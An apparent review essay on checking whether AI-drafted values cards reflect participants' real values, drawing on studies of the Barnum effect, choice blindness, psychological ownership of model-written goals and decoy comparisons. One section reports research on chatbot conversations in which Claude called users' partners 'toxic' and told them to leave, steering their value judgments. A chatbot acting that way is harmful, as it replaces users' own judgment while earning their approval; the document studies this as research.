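The students were less gullible about the individual statements, accepting 10.2 of the 13 on average. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Sixteen gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two marked every statement true, so at least 14 of those sixteen rejected or doubted part of the text.

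Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of single statements. Once enough of a sketch seems right, people accept all of it, and then approve of the method that produced it. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. This is a good reason to have participants mark each line of a values card separately. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card might have kept the line about her beliefs guiding her decisions and struck out the one about loyalty and blessing.

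Most people are critical of themselves at times, so Forer's students were probably right when they said that they were. Their mistake was to think that the sketch had been written about them in particular. People can make the same mistake about values. A person who has thought hard about honesty and cares deeply about it will, on reflection, endorse a card that says so. But the card would fit her neighbour just as well, so her endorsement is no evidence that the interview revealed anything about her. This may partly explain why 95% of participants in Moral Graph Elicitation accepted a substitute taken from somebody else's interview.

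Readers also help make a general text fit them. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines posts on Chinese social media by people who use the chatbot DeepSeek for fortune-telling, many of whom call it highly or even "scarily" accurate. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect, in which users match general statements to details of their own lives. It adds that people are more eager to post about an astonishingly accurate reading than a dull miss, so the posts exaggerate how often users are impressed. A participant who reads about "feelings of loyalty and blessing" can likewise search her memory for a time she had them, and will probably find one.

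Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) applied Forer's idea to AI in a controlled experiment, reported in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* Their 238 participants filled in questionnaires on astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had invented all the predictions, and gave favourable ones to a random half of the participants and unfavourable ones to the other half.

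Participants rated the predictions on seven-point scales. The researchers estimated the perceived validity of a favourable AI prediction at 5.10 for their statistical model's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. Astrological predictions scored 0.66 points lower, while those from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI ones. Participants rated the predictions slightly higher for being personal than for being valid, although nothing about them was personal. The researchers found no good evidence that more analytic thinkers were more sceptical.

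Flattery affected participants' ratings more than the supposed source did. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than favourable ones. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports that the same participants also found favourable predictions more personal, more reliable and more useful. This is a serious concern for values cards because nearly all of them are flattering. Few people would object to being told that they treasure intimacy in friendship or follow their curiosity.

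The rest of the result applies less well to values cards. The participants had no memories against which to check a prediction about their future investing, but a person reading her card has just talked about its subject for 15 minutes. The experiment also had no genuine predictions for comparison. A score of 5.10 shows that people find invented predictions fairly convincing, but they might have found accurate ones much more convincing. For values cards, the equivalent comparison would be between a person's own card and a decoy from someone else's interview.

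### Failing to notice a swapped answer

A participant can compare a card with her own earlier answers, but experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that somebody has swapped one's answer, suggest that this is weak protection against a wrong card. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of 15 trials, a card trick gave them the picture they had rejected. They missed 87% of these swaps at the time.

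A preference for one face over another may be fleeting. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half the participants rated statements about general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare ahead of their personal integrity. The rest rated statements about topical issues, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

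The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing versions of those statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had marked 8 for forbidding the surveillance now had an 8 beside a statement in favour of it. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two for which the statement had been reversed. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter summed up each position aloud, in the form "so you do agree that…".

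Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. The undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the original opinions were not lukewarm. Participants noticed more often when their rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of reversals when the original rating was at either end of the scale. People who described themselves as having strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice, though politically active people seemed to notice more of the reversals on topical issues.

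Wu (2026) brought language models into this line of research in *Aligning to Illusions*. The study tested the kind of judgment that companies collect to train chatbots, in which a person reads two AI replies and picks the better one. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

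We can't use that figure to estimate how often people would miss a wrong values card. Wu's participants read unfamiliar AI replies on subjects they had no stake in, such as why Lucifer is called the morning star. They also saw only one reply on the second page, so they had nothing to compare it with. Hall and colleagues used opinions that people had some reason to care about, and their participants caught nearly half the reversals. A card about a pregnancy scare in college and the faith that followed is even more personal, and the woman it describes may well be better at spotting errors in it, though neither experiment tested that.

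Cards also contain subtler errors than swapped answers. Hall and colleagues changed "forbidden" to "permitted", while a language model is more likely to broaden a belief about Christianity to cover all religions or to add a feeling that nobody mentioned. People who miss a complete reversal of their opinion can presumably miss these changes too. A card also has the same implied authority as the clipboard, because it is presented as a record of what the participant has just said.

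### Courtesy or misrecognition

A participant who says nothing about a swap may have noticed it and kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. To make correction easy, Hall and colleagues told participants that there was no time limit, that the experimenters had no moral or political agenda, and that they would not judge anyone's opinions. Participants could also attribute an altered answer to a common mistake, such as misreading the question or ticking the wrong box, and most of those who noticed the change gave an explanation of this kind.

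The researchers also asked participants three times afterwards whether they had suspected anything, hinting more strongly each time, and showed them how the slip worked before the last question. Participants who had just argued against their own opinions would have liked to say they had suspected something all along, but few did, and the others seemed truly surprised. Courtesy therefore probably doesn't explain most of the accepted reversals.

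However, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, report evidence of covert detection, meaning that some participants register the swap without mentioning it. They measured pupil widening, a sign of detection that does not depend on what people say. But a wider pupil cannot show whether a person consciously knew something was wrong and kept quiet out of courtesy, or only had a reaction that she never put into words.

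Wu's participants left clues in their written explanations. Raters, who were themselves language models, sorted all 200 by which reply the explanation drew on, and Wu then checked the results by hand:

| What the explanation drew on | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the participant reported the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The reply the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | A remark about details of Columbus's plans that only the chosen reply contained |
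| The swapped reply on the page | 42 | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped reply contained |
| Neither reply in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Wu treats the 34.5% as a sign of implicit memory. These participants did not object to the swap, but their reasons still matched the reply they had chosen. A researcher who looked only at whether people objected would have missed this trace of the original choice.

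A more ordinary possibility is that many participants did not read the text in front of them. They had finished reading both replies less than a second before the new page appeared, so they may have written their reasons from memory, without hiding any disagreement or mistaking the wrong text for their own. Many of the 71 vague explanations could also have come from memory. Only the 42 explanations that drew on the swapped text, about a fifth of the total, clearly show misrecognition.

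In a questionnaire at the end of Wu's study, some participants described the swap even though they had not objected at the time, including nine who had not reported any swaps. These nine are the most likely to have noticed and kept quiet out of courtesy, although asking people whether anything seemed odd can also lead them to reinterpret a vague unease as knowledge. Wu thinks the difference between noticing and not noticing doesn't matter for training chatbots, because a false label does the same damage either way. It matters a good deal for a values card, because a participant who noticed the error still holds her own value and could state it if someone made that easy, while one who accepted the text may start to think of herself in its terms. Wu cites studies in which undetected swaps influenced people's later choices and even their voting intentions.

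### Why good reasons are not proof

A researcher who doubts a participant's yes will naturally ask her to explain it. If she can say at length why the value matters to her, it seems unlikely that she is just being agreeable, but her explanation may not show that the value is hers. Hall and colleagues recorded people explaining opinions that they had not expressed.

Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts and judged what position each speaker held. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed position for undetected reversals, and 0.59 with the speaker's actual answer for genuine ones. The raters could therefore tell a speaker's position at least as easily from explanations of reversed answers as from explanations of genuine answers. In all, 53% of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original opinion, clearly enough for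 all three raters to agree on it. In Wu's study, explanations of undetected swaps were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write.

People can say yes to statements that are not theirs because they can explain a choice without remembering how they made it. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they cited differences that did not exist. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a similar effect in a technique stage magicians call forcing, in which the performer steers a spectator to one option and the spectator reports having chosen freely. A person whom a chatbot has steered to a values card could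 explain just as sincerely how she arrived at it.

One explanation for the responses in the park is that many people see something in both sides of a hard question. Hall and colleagues resist the more drastic conclusion that these people had no real opinions, since it would imply that about half the Swedish population had no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. Someone who worries about both terrorism and surveillance can argue honestly for either policy, and the rating in front of her determines which side she argues for. Her reasons are then her own, but they do not show that she holds the position they support. The same goes for a participant who explains why curiosity matters to her after reading a card about curiosity, when she could have spoken just as warmly about discipline.

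The timing of a reason therefore matters more than its fluency. A participant who explains a card while looking at it can build her explanation from the text, as the 42 people in Wu's study did. Something she said before the card existed, such as a story about a choice she once made and what she noticed at the time, cannot have come from that text. It is better evidence, provided that the chatbot's questions had not already suggested the point. It is also hard to attribute a reason to agreeableness when it counts against part of the card, as when the Christian participant explained why the card could not apply to Muslims or Buddhists.

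## Immediate ratings of agreement, accuracy and ownership

The simplest way to check a value statement is to show it to the participant and ask her to rate it immediately. The meaning of her rating depends on how the researcher words the question, because she can agree with a statement that doesn't describe her, or want to live by one that still sounds like someone else wrote it.

### Four questions that sound alike

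| Wording | What a yes claims | Who might say yes without holding the value | Who might say no while holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I agree with this" | The statement is right or reasonable | Someone who admires the value in other people | Someone who objects to one phrase |
| "This describes me accurately" | It fits what she is like now | Someone whose card would fit nearly everybody | Someone who falls short of the value and knows it |
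| "This reflects what I truly want" | She wants it for herself | Someone who likes the idea of wanting it | Someone who sees it as a duty |
| "This is mine" | It belongs to her | Someone who worked hard on the wording | Someone who knows that a model wrote the text |

The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card could call it accurate and still object to it, because she did not agree with it as a rule for everyone. The Moral Graph Elicitation survey question about whether the values "express what you care about" measures something between how accurately the values describe a person and whether the person wants to have them.

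Psychologists have a short questionnaire for the feeling that something is "mine", which they call psychological ownership. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, used a version with four items, which they adapted from earlier work by Pierce and colleagues. Participants rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers averaged the answers:

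- "I feel like these are my goals" is the plainest of the four.
- "I feel a very high degree of personal ownership for these goals" sets a higher bar, so someone with a mild sense of ownership might disagree.
- "It is difficult for me to think of these goals as being mine" runs the other way, and the researchers reverse its score.
- "I feel a strong sense of personal connection to the goals listed above" could also be true of goals that somebody else chose.

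A researcher could replace "these goals" with "this value". The one reversed item gives only a little protection against acquiescence. Someone who strongly agrees with all four items scores 7 on three of them and, after the reversal, 1 on the fourth. The average is 5.5, which looks like a healthy sense of ownership. If two of the four items were reversed, the same person would average 4, the midpoint.

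Ownership is a feeling about a thing. People develop it by controlling the thing, putting something of themselves into it and knowing it closely. Ownership differs from self-concordance, a term Chi and colleagues take from the psychologists Sheldon and Elliot (1999). A goal is self-concordant to the degree that it expresses the person's lasting interests and values.

A woman who loves painting might get a plan from her doctor to paint every evening. The plan suits her interests but may feel like an instruction. If she writes herself a note to clear out the garage, that goal is entirely her own but has little to do with her lasting interests. Researchers studying drafted values mainly want to measure something like self-concordance, the fit between a goal and a person's lasting interests. But ownership is easier to ask about, because people can report a feeling more reliably than they can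 judge which of their interests will last.

### Goals people wrote and goals they retyped

Chi and colleagues tested how these ratings change when a language model does the writing. In early 2026 they recruited 470 US adults through Prolific, excluding anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had been rewarding and frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two groups.

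People in one group read a short explanation of "SMART" goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), then wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For people in the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted three SMART goals in the first person, based on what they had written about their year. These participants had to retype the goals word for word, so that both groups typed a similar amount.

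| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Retyped the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| SMART quality, scored by another language model (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| "To what extent do you feel YOU authored these goals?" (0–100) | 94.9 | 35.8 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| The goal "reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Commitment to the goal (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Feeling capable of achieving it (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
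| Knowing what the goal requires (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The model wrote better goals by the SMART standard, and human raters who scored a sample of 90 goals agreed. But participants felt that the model's goals were much less their own, and were less inclined to say the goals reflected what they truly wanted. They understood the two kinds of goal about equally well, so the people who retyped goals were not simply rating everything low, and understanding a goal clearly did not make it feel like their own.

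Some of these figures look low only in comparison with the ratings people gave their own goals. The model's goals averaged 4.92 for "what I truly want", while people's own goals averaged 6.30. Because 4.92 is above the midpoint, a study with only the model's goals might have reported that participants tended to endorse them. Moral Graph Elicitation had no equivalent group of people who wrote their own cards.

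Ownership ratings also varied widely around the average of 4.19. The standard deviation was 1.90 among people who retyped goals, compared with 0.86 among people who wrote them. Some participants evidently felt strong ownership of the model's goals, while others felt little.

After two weeks, 332 participants came back. Before seeing their goals again, they wrote down what they could remember of them, and GPT-4o scored their answers for the topic and for details such as amounts and deadlines. People who had written their own goals remembered both better, even though the model's goals contained more numbers and dates, which might have made them easier to remember. They also reported acting on more of their goals, an average of 1.95 out of three, compared with 1.43 for people whose goals the model wrote.

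Average ownership in the group with the model's goals was 4.23 at the follow-up, almost unchanged from the start. Commitment to self-written goals fell slightly but was still well above commitment to the model's goals.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can be informative. Participants were willing to give low ratings to fluent, well-structured text about their own lives, and the group that gave lower ratings also did less about its goals. But the experiment doesn't establish that these differences arose because the model wrote the words. People who wrote their own goals also chose the topics, while the model chose them for everyone else. It was instructed to cover clearly different themes and avoid medical, legal or crisis-related matters, so someone whose year had revolved around an illness might have received three goals about other things.

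A third group, in which people chose their goals and the model only worded them, would separate the two explanations. This condition would also be closer to a values interview, where the participant supplies at least some of the content. Participants in Chi and colleagues' study could not edit the model's goals, whereas those in Moral Graph Elicitation could ask for changes.

The figures for action are self-reported. A vague goal may also be easier to act on than a precise one, since almost any healthy meal is a step towards eating better, while few everyday actions count towards a plan to run on three mornings a week. That could explain some of the difference between the groups, although people rated their own goals as more difficult.

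Unlike a value, a goal is also a plan, so it is a problem if the person who holds it doesn't act on it. A value may already guide her choices before anyone writes it down, and she may go on living by it after forgetting what the card said. Low ownership of a drafted goal predicts that the person will neglect it, but low ownership of a card may mean only that she would have worded the value differently.

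### What the mediation analysis can support

Chi and colleagues conclude that people were less motivated because they felt less ownership. They base this on mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third variable and a part that doesn't. The part that runs through ownership is a product:

*indirect effect = (difference in ownership between the groups) × (change in the outcome for each point of ownership, among people in the same group)*

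People who retyped goals scored 2.03 points lower on ownership. For a participant with average confidence in her own abilities, the researchers estimate that retyping had an indirect effect on commitment, through ownership, of 1.29 points, which implies that each point of ownership went with roughly 0.6 of a point of commitment. Ownership therefore accounts for about 85% of the 1.52-point gap in commitment. For "what I truly want" and for feeling capable, they detected no remaining difference between the groups after accounting for ownership. SMART quality explained none of these gaps.

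These percentages do not conclusively show that ownership explains the other ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals but could not randomly assign how much ownership each person felt. If the model happened to pick goals that suited one participant but not another, the first would report more ownership, more commitment and more desire for the goals. Ownership would then appear to explain the other two ratings, even though all three resulted from how well the goals suited each person.

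The questions also overlap. A person who feels "a strong sense of personal connection" to a goal will tend to say that it reflects what she truly wants, since the two statements mean nearly the same thing. She answered both within minutes, so her mood and her way of using the scale affected both answers. An analysis that treated wanting the goal as the cause of feeling that it is one's own might look just as convincing. SMART quality was at a disadvantage in the comparison because the model's goals were almost uniformly good, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

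The link with later action is more persuasive, because participants rated their ownership two weeks before reporting what they had done. Acting on the goals therefore could not have produced the earlier ratings, and Chi and colleagues call the causal direction unambiguous for this reason. But a good fit between goal and person could still have produced both the ratings and the action. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, and the estimate is imprecise. The indirect effect was 0.41 on the model's logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.81.

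They also found that participants with little general confidence in their abilities lost more ownership when the model wrote their goals. The resulting drop in commitment was about 55% larger for people well below average in confidence than for people well above it. This complicates comparisons between people, because two participants could hold the same value equally firmly and still give a card different ownership ratings.

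### Whether more input makes a text one's own

Research on AI-assisted writing helps explain the ownership scores. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had people produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Participants sometimes wrote the whole story and sometimes wrote only a prompt, from which GPT-3.5 generated one. They rated their ownership on four seven-point questions similar to those above. The first experiment had usable data from 31 participants and the second from 34.

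| What the participant wrote | Ownership, first experiment | Ownership, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer prompts increased people's sense of ownership up to 150 words, partly because people put more of the plot into them and so got back a story closer to the one they had in mind. Even participants who wrote more words than the finished story contained felt it was less theirs than a story they had written alone. The scores for self-written work are very close to those in the study of goals, which suggests that people usually give their own short texts a little over 6.

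If this carries over to values, even a long interview will not make a card drafted by a model feel fully like the participant's own. A low ownership score would then be normal even for an accurate card, so researchers should be careful about using ownership to judge a single card. Ownership scores are better suited to comparing two ways of drafting cards.

Some people connect ownership with effort. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked ten knowledge workers to do without language models for four days. Three of them described their usual AI-assisted work as "not their own" because they had spent less time and effort on it. This describes how they produced the work, which might still express their views perfectly well.

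Willingness to put one's name to a text also differs from feeling that one owns it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people could use AI-written text for postcards. Participants did not consider themselves owners or authors of the AI's text, but they did not publicly credit the AI either. So if a participant shares her values card under her own name, that does not show that she feels it is hers.

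Studies disagree about whether personalizing a text increases people's sense of ownership. Draxler and colleagues found that personalization made no difference, but that people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI assistance lowered ownership by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalization restored 0.43 points. Personalization could be a problem for values research, because a card that mentions a participant's time in college may feel more like hers without describing her values any more accurately.

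Some evidence suggests that editing may help people feel more ownership of the text. Joshi and Vogel describe work by Li and colleagues in which people felt less ownership when the AI did most of the writing than when it edited what they had written. They also cite Lehmann and colleagues, who found that people felt more ownership when they had to accept suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. According to the review in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), whole-paragraph suggestions reduce ownership more than single-sentence ones.

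Asking a model for revisions is different from editing. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) had 300 people describe a goal, such as walking more or spending less time on screens, and gave most of them a small app that a language model had built for it. The researchers randomly varied whether participants could ask for changes in ordinary language and whether the model knew about their interests. Apps felt more like participants' own when they were tailored to their interests. Being able to ask for changes had no detectable effect, and participants said they found it hard to turn what they wanted into a prompt.

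Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation also had to ask a chatbot for changes. If the findings on apps apply here, that option may have done little to make the cards feel like theirs. A text box where participants could delete and rewrite lines would be closer to the conditions in which people feel more ownership. Chi and colleagues recommend going further and starting from the user's own draft, although they did not test this.

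### Edits and rejections as evidence

Edits record what a participant objected to. To change a line, she has to read it, compare it with what she thinks and put in some effort. Someone who is only being polite or wants to finish quickly has little reason to do this. An edit that changes the meaning is therefore better evidence of careful consideration than a high rating.

Many edits don't change what a value card tells a chatbot to do. Replacing "kindness" with "compassion" may reflect taste, but limiting the "Religious Adherence" card to fellow Christians would change the instruction. Researchers could sort edits by whether the participant narrowed the statement, removed something the model had invented, restored something it had left out or only adjusted the style.

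A card with no edits is hard to interpret, because the participant may have found nothing wrong or may have barely read it. Researchers can check how closely participants read by adding a line that contradicts the transcript to each card and counting how many people remove it. If most leave the false line in place, the absence of other edits is weak evidence that participants agree with their cards. The researchers would have to explain the trick afterwards and delete the line, so that nobody leaves with a false description of themselves.

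In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, people who revised their apps more often reported less satisfaction and less ownership. Participants chose how many times to revise, so this doesn't show that revising lowered the ratings. People who got a poor app probably had more reason to keep changing it. A values study could easily show the same pattern. Suppose one participant corrects her card four times and rates it 5 out of 7, while another glances at hers and gives it a 7. There is more evidence that the first participant weighed her answer, even though her rating is lower. A team that tunes its interview to maximize ratings could end up favoring participants who only glance at their cards.

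People value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves, whatever its quality, and Chi and colleagues suggest that formulating a goal may work the same way. A participant who has spent ten minutes repairing a card may come to like it for that reason alone. The content of her edits is therefore better evidence than how much she likes the result.

If nobody in a study rejects a card outright, either the interviews were excellent or rejecting a card was too awkward. Readers could judge which if the study also reported how many people rejected their first card and what they wanted instead. A button marked "this isn't me, start again" would make rejecting a card as easy as accepting it.

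### Approval of conversations that may distort judgment

Ratings from ordinary chatbot use show that people can approve of conversations in which the chatbot's judgment may be replacing their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, lead her to value judgments that were not authentically hers, or lead her to act against her values. The risk to value judgments arises when users hand moral questions over to the chatbot. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong in a relationship, and the chatbot called their partners "toxic" or told the users to leave.

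Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations carries a severe risk of distorting the user's value judgments, based on a sample of 1.5 million from December 2025. To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting value judgments, and also for those with a similar risk to beliefs or actions.

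Approval was instead substantially below the baseline when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened and that users had made a value judgment or taken an action that was not true to their values. In some of the cases with actions, users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then told it "it wasn't me". Approval stayed above the baseline when users had come to hold false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

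The drop in approval doesn't show that approval falls whenever a value judgment goes wrong. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, and people who tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice are more likely to give it a thumbs down. The case of false beliefs suggests instead that people keep approving as long as they don't notice the error.

The finding about above-baseline approval also has a weakness, because the researchers compared flagged conversations with an average over the whole period. During that time, overall approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations were therefore concentrated in months when users rated conversations in general more highly, which could by itself produce some of the difference. Comparing conversations from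 the same month would remove this problem. The sample also includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation rather than a particular piece of advice.

These users were also asking for verdicts, whereas a values interview is supposed to draw out what the participant already thinks, so the approval rates can't be transferred from one to the other. But the problem of timing applies to both. In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgment had demonstrably gone wrong. They warn that such cases may still exist, since their method could detect only regret that users expressed in the same conversation. A rating at the end of an interview has the same limitation, because the participant has not yet had occasion to use the value or to regret it.

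### How much a high rating tells

A high rating is evidence that a participant holds a value only to the extent that people who hold it give high ratings more often than people who don't. Suppose 200 people rate a card, and half of them hold the value on it. Of the 100 who hold it, 95 give a high rating, but so do 80 of the 100 who don't, because the text is flattering or vague, or because saying no would be awkward.

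In that case 175 people give a high rating, and 95 of them, or 54%, hold the value, which is barely more than the 50% who hold it among all 200. Only 25 people give a low rating, and 5 of them, or 20%, hold the value. A low rating is much more informative here, which is a good reason to study the few dissatisfied participants instead of treating them as noise around a high average rating.

The researchers would see only that 87.5% of participants rated their cards highly. They would see the same figure if 91% of participants held the values on their cards and only 10% of the others gave high ratings. The interview would have succeeded in the second case and been close to worthless in the first. To tell which case applies, the researchers need to know how people rate statements of values they don't hold.

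## Choosing the statement from among alternatives

Researchers can mix decoys in with the real cards to learn how people rate values they don't hold. In the imaginary study above, 87.5% of participants gave their own card a high rating. If 80% also gave a decoy a high rating, the interview accounts for only 7.5 percentage points of its apparent success, compared with 77.5 points if only 10% did.

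The same subtraction works for a single participant:

*decoy-corrected score = rating of her own statement − average rating of the decoys*

Someone who gives 7 out of 7 to her own card and to every decoy scores 0. Someone who gives her own card a 5 and the decoys an average of 2 scores 3. The second person rated her card lower, but her ratings are better evidence that she read it and cared what it said. Subtracting the decoys' average also cancels out acquiescence and generous use of the scale, provided that these raise both ratings equally. It might not cancel out politeness, because a participant who knows which card the chatbot wrote for her may be polite only about that one. The comparison should therefore be blind, so that she doesn't know where each statement came from.

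A participant can get a low score without merely being agreeable, because a decoy from a stranger's interview may describe a value she also holds. She could give top marks to her own card about honesty and a stranger's card about kindness, and be right about both. The average across a study is easier to interpret. If it is close to zero, participants' own cards fit them hardly better than other people's cards.

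Researchers can also ask participants to choose one statement from several, so that participants can't simply agree with every statement they see. A participant who picks at random from four statements has a 25% chance of picking her own. Suppose 70% of participants pick their own, and those who can't tell the statements apart guess at random. The share who can tell them apart is then (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 60%.

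### What to put beside the participant's statement

| Alternative | What it suggests if she prefers her own card | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her own wording from before the draft | The draft makes her point at least as well as she did | She will recognise her words, and may simply prefer better prose |
| Another participant's statement | The card fits her better than a stranger's | The topic may give away which card is hers |
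| A generic statement | The card captures something particular about her | She may sincerely hold the generic value too |
| An opposite statement | She knows roughly which side she is on | Hardly anyone would choose the opposite |
| A near miss, which differs in one commitment | She has noticed that commitment and accepts it | It is difficult to write |

Opposites make the test too easy. Suppose two of the four statements in the example are opposites that nobody would choose. Participants who can't tell the other two apart now have a 50% chance of picking their own, so the same 70% result means only 40% can tell them apart. Choosing a card over its opposite also doesn't show whether it is better than the many other cards on the same side of the question.

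A generic statement is a harder test because of the Forer effect, but a near miss best tests whether a participant understands what her card implies. For the "Religious Adherence" card, a near miss could say, in the same tone and length, that ChatGPT should help Christian users, rather than all users, adhere to their beliefs. The woman who wrote "Yes exactly" would presumably have chosen the near miss, and the researchers would have learned of her objection even if she had not volunteered it.

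Her choice would then correct the card, so researchers shouldn't count it as a failure to recognise her own value. They should also base near misses on something the participant said firmly in the interview, not on a phrase the model invented.

Participants can also compare a draft with their own wording. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model used one of these responses to draft another paragraph, which the writers edited until it reflected their opinion. They then said which paragraph they preferred for communicating that opinion.

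Editing the draft before the choice is a good idea for values cards too, because it removes obvious errors. But a participant will recognize a paragraph she wrote a few minutes earlier, so the choice can't be blind. The question can also lead her to choose the better-written statement, which may not be the one closer to what she thinks. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation likewise voted on which value was wiser without being asked which one was their own.

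### A blind test with four personas

Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* compared a model's portrait of each participant with several alternatives. Over about a month, the 20 participants sent an average of 159 messages each to Day, a chatbot instructed to behave like a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values, so the researchers could see what a model would infer from ordinary talk about work, friends and hobbies.

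Participants also filled in a 57-question survey that measures 19 values, and wrote three questions they would ask a potential friend. A language model then answered five questions on each participant's behalf: one about wealth, one about whether community or individual freedom matters more, and the participant's own three. It answered each question as four different personas:

- The chat persona drew on a profile and shared memories that another model had compiled from the conversations.
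- The survey persona had only the person's scores on the 19 values.
- The random persona had randomly generated scores and no information about the person.
- The opposite persona had instructions to contradict what the chats suggested about the person while remaining believable.

Participants saw the four answers in random order, without labels, and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers converted the averages to a 0–100 scale by subtracting 1, dividing by 5 and multiplying by 100.

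| Persona | Wealth (1–6) | Community or freedom (1–6) | Personal questions (1–6) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77 |
| Survey | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73 |
| Random | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51 |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35 |

Scores are converted from average ratings, so a score of 77 does not mean that 77% of the answers were right. An average rating of 3.5, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings, converts to 50. A random persona, based on no information about the participant, scored 51. Some people gave it middling ratings because it seemed nice, or general enough to fit any set of values.

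The random persona is therefore the most useful decoy here. Subtracting its score of 51 from the chat persona's 77 leaves a decoy-corrected score of 26 points, or 1.3 points on the six-point scale. The advantage is real but much smaller than it looks from the 77 alone. The chat persona's lead over the opposite persona is 42 points, so a study that used only opposites would have made it look far more successful.

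The choice of decoy also affects which questions the chat persona seems to answer best. On the personal questions, it beat the opposite persona by 2.56 points, its widest lead, but beat the random persona by only 1.13 points, its narrowest. Yun, Su and Wang take the wide lead over the opposite persona as a sign that personas based on conversations capture an individual's voice better than generic ones. But the random persona is the generic one, and compared with it, knowing the person helped least on the personal questions. The opposite persona may have done badly on these questions because it contradicted details of the person's life, which would make it easy to spot.

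With only 20 participants, these figures are imprecise. On wealth, the chat persona led the random persona by 1.25 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way, estimated from the spread of the ratings and treating the two sets as independent. Its overall lead over the survey persona was only 4 points on the 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited participants through personal and professional networks, and their average age was 23, so the results may not apply to older people or to strangers.

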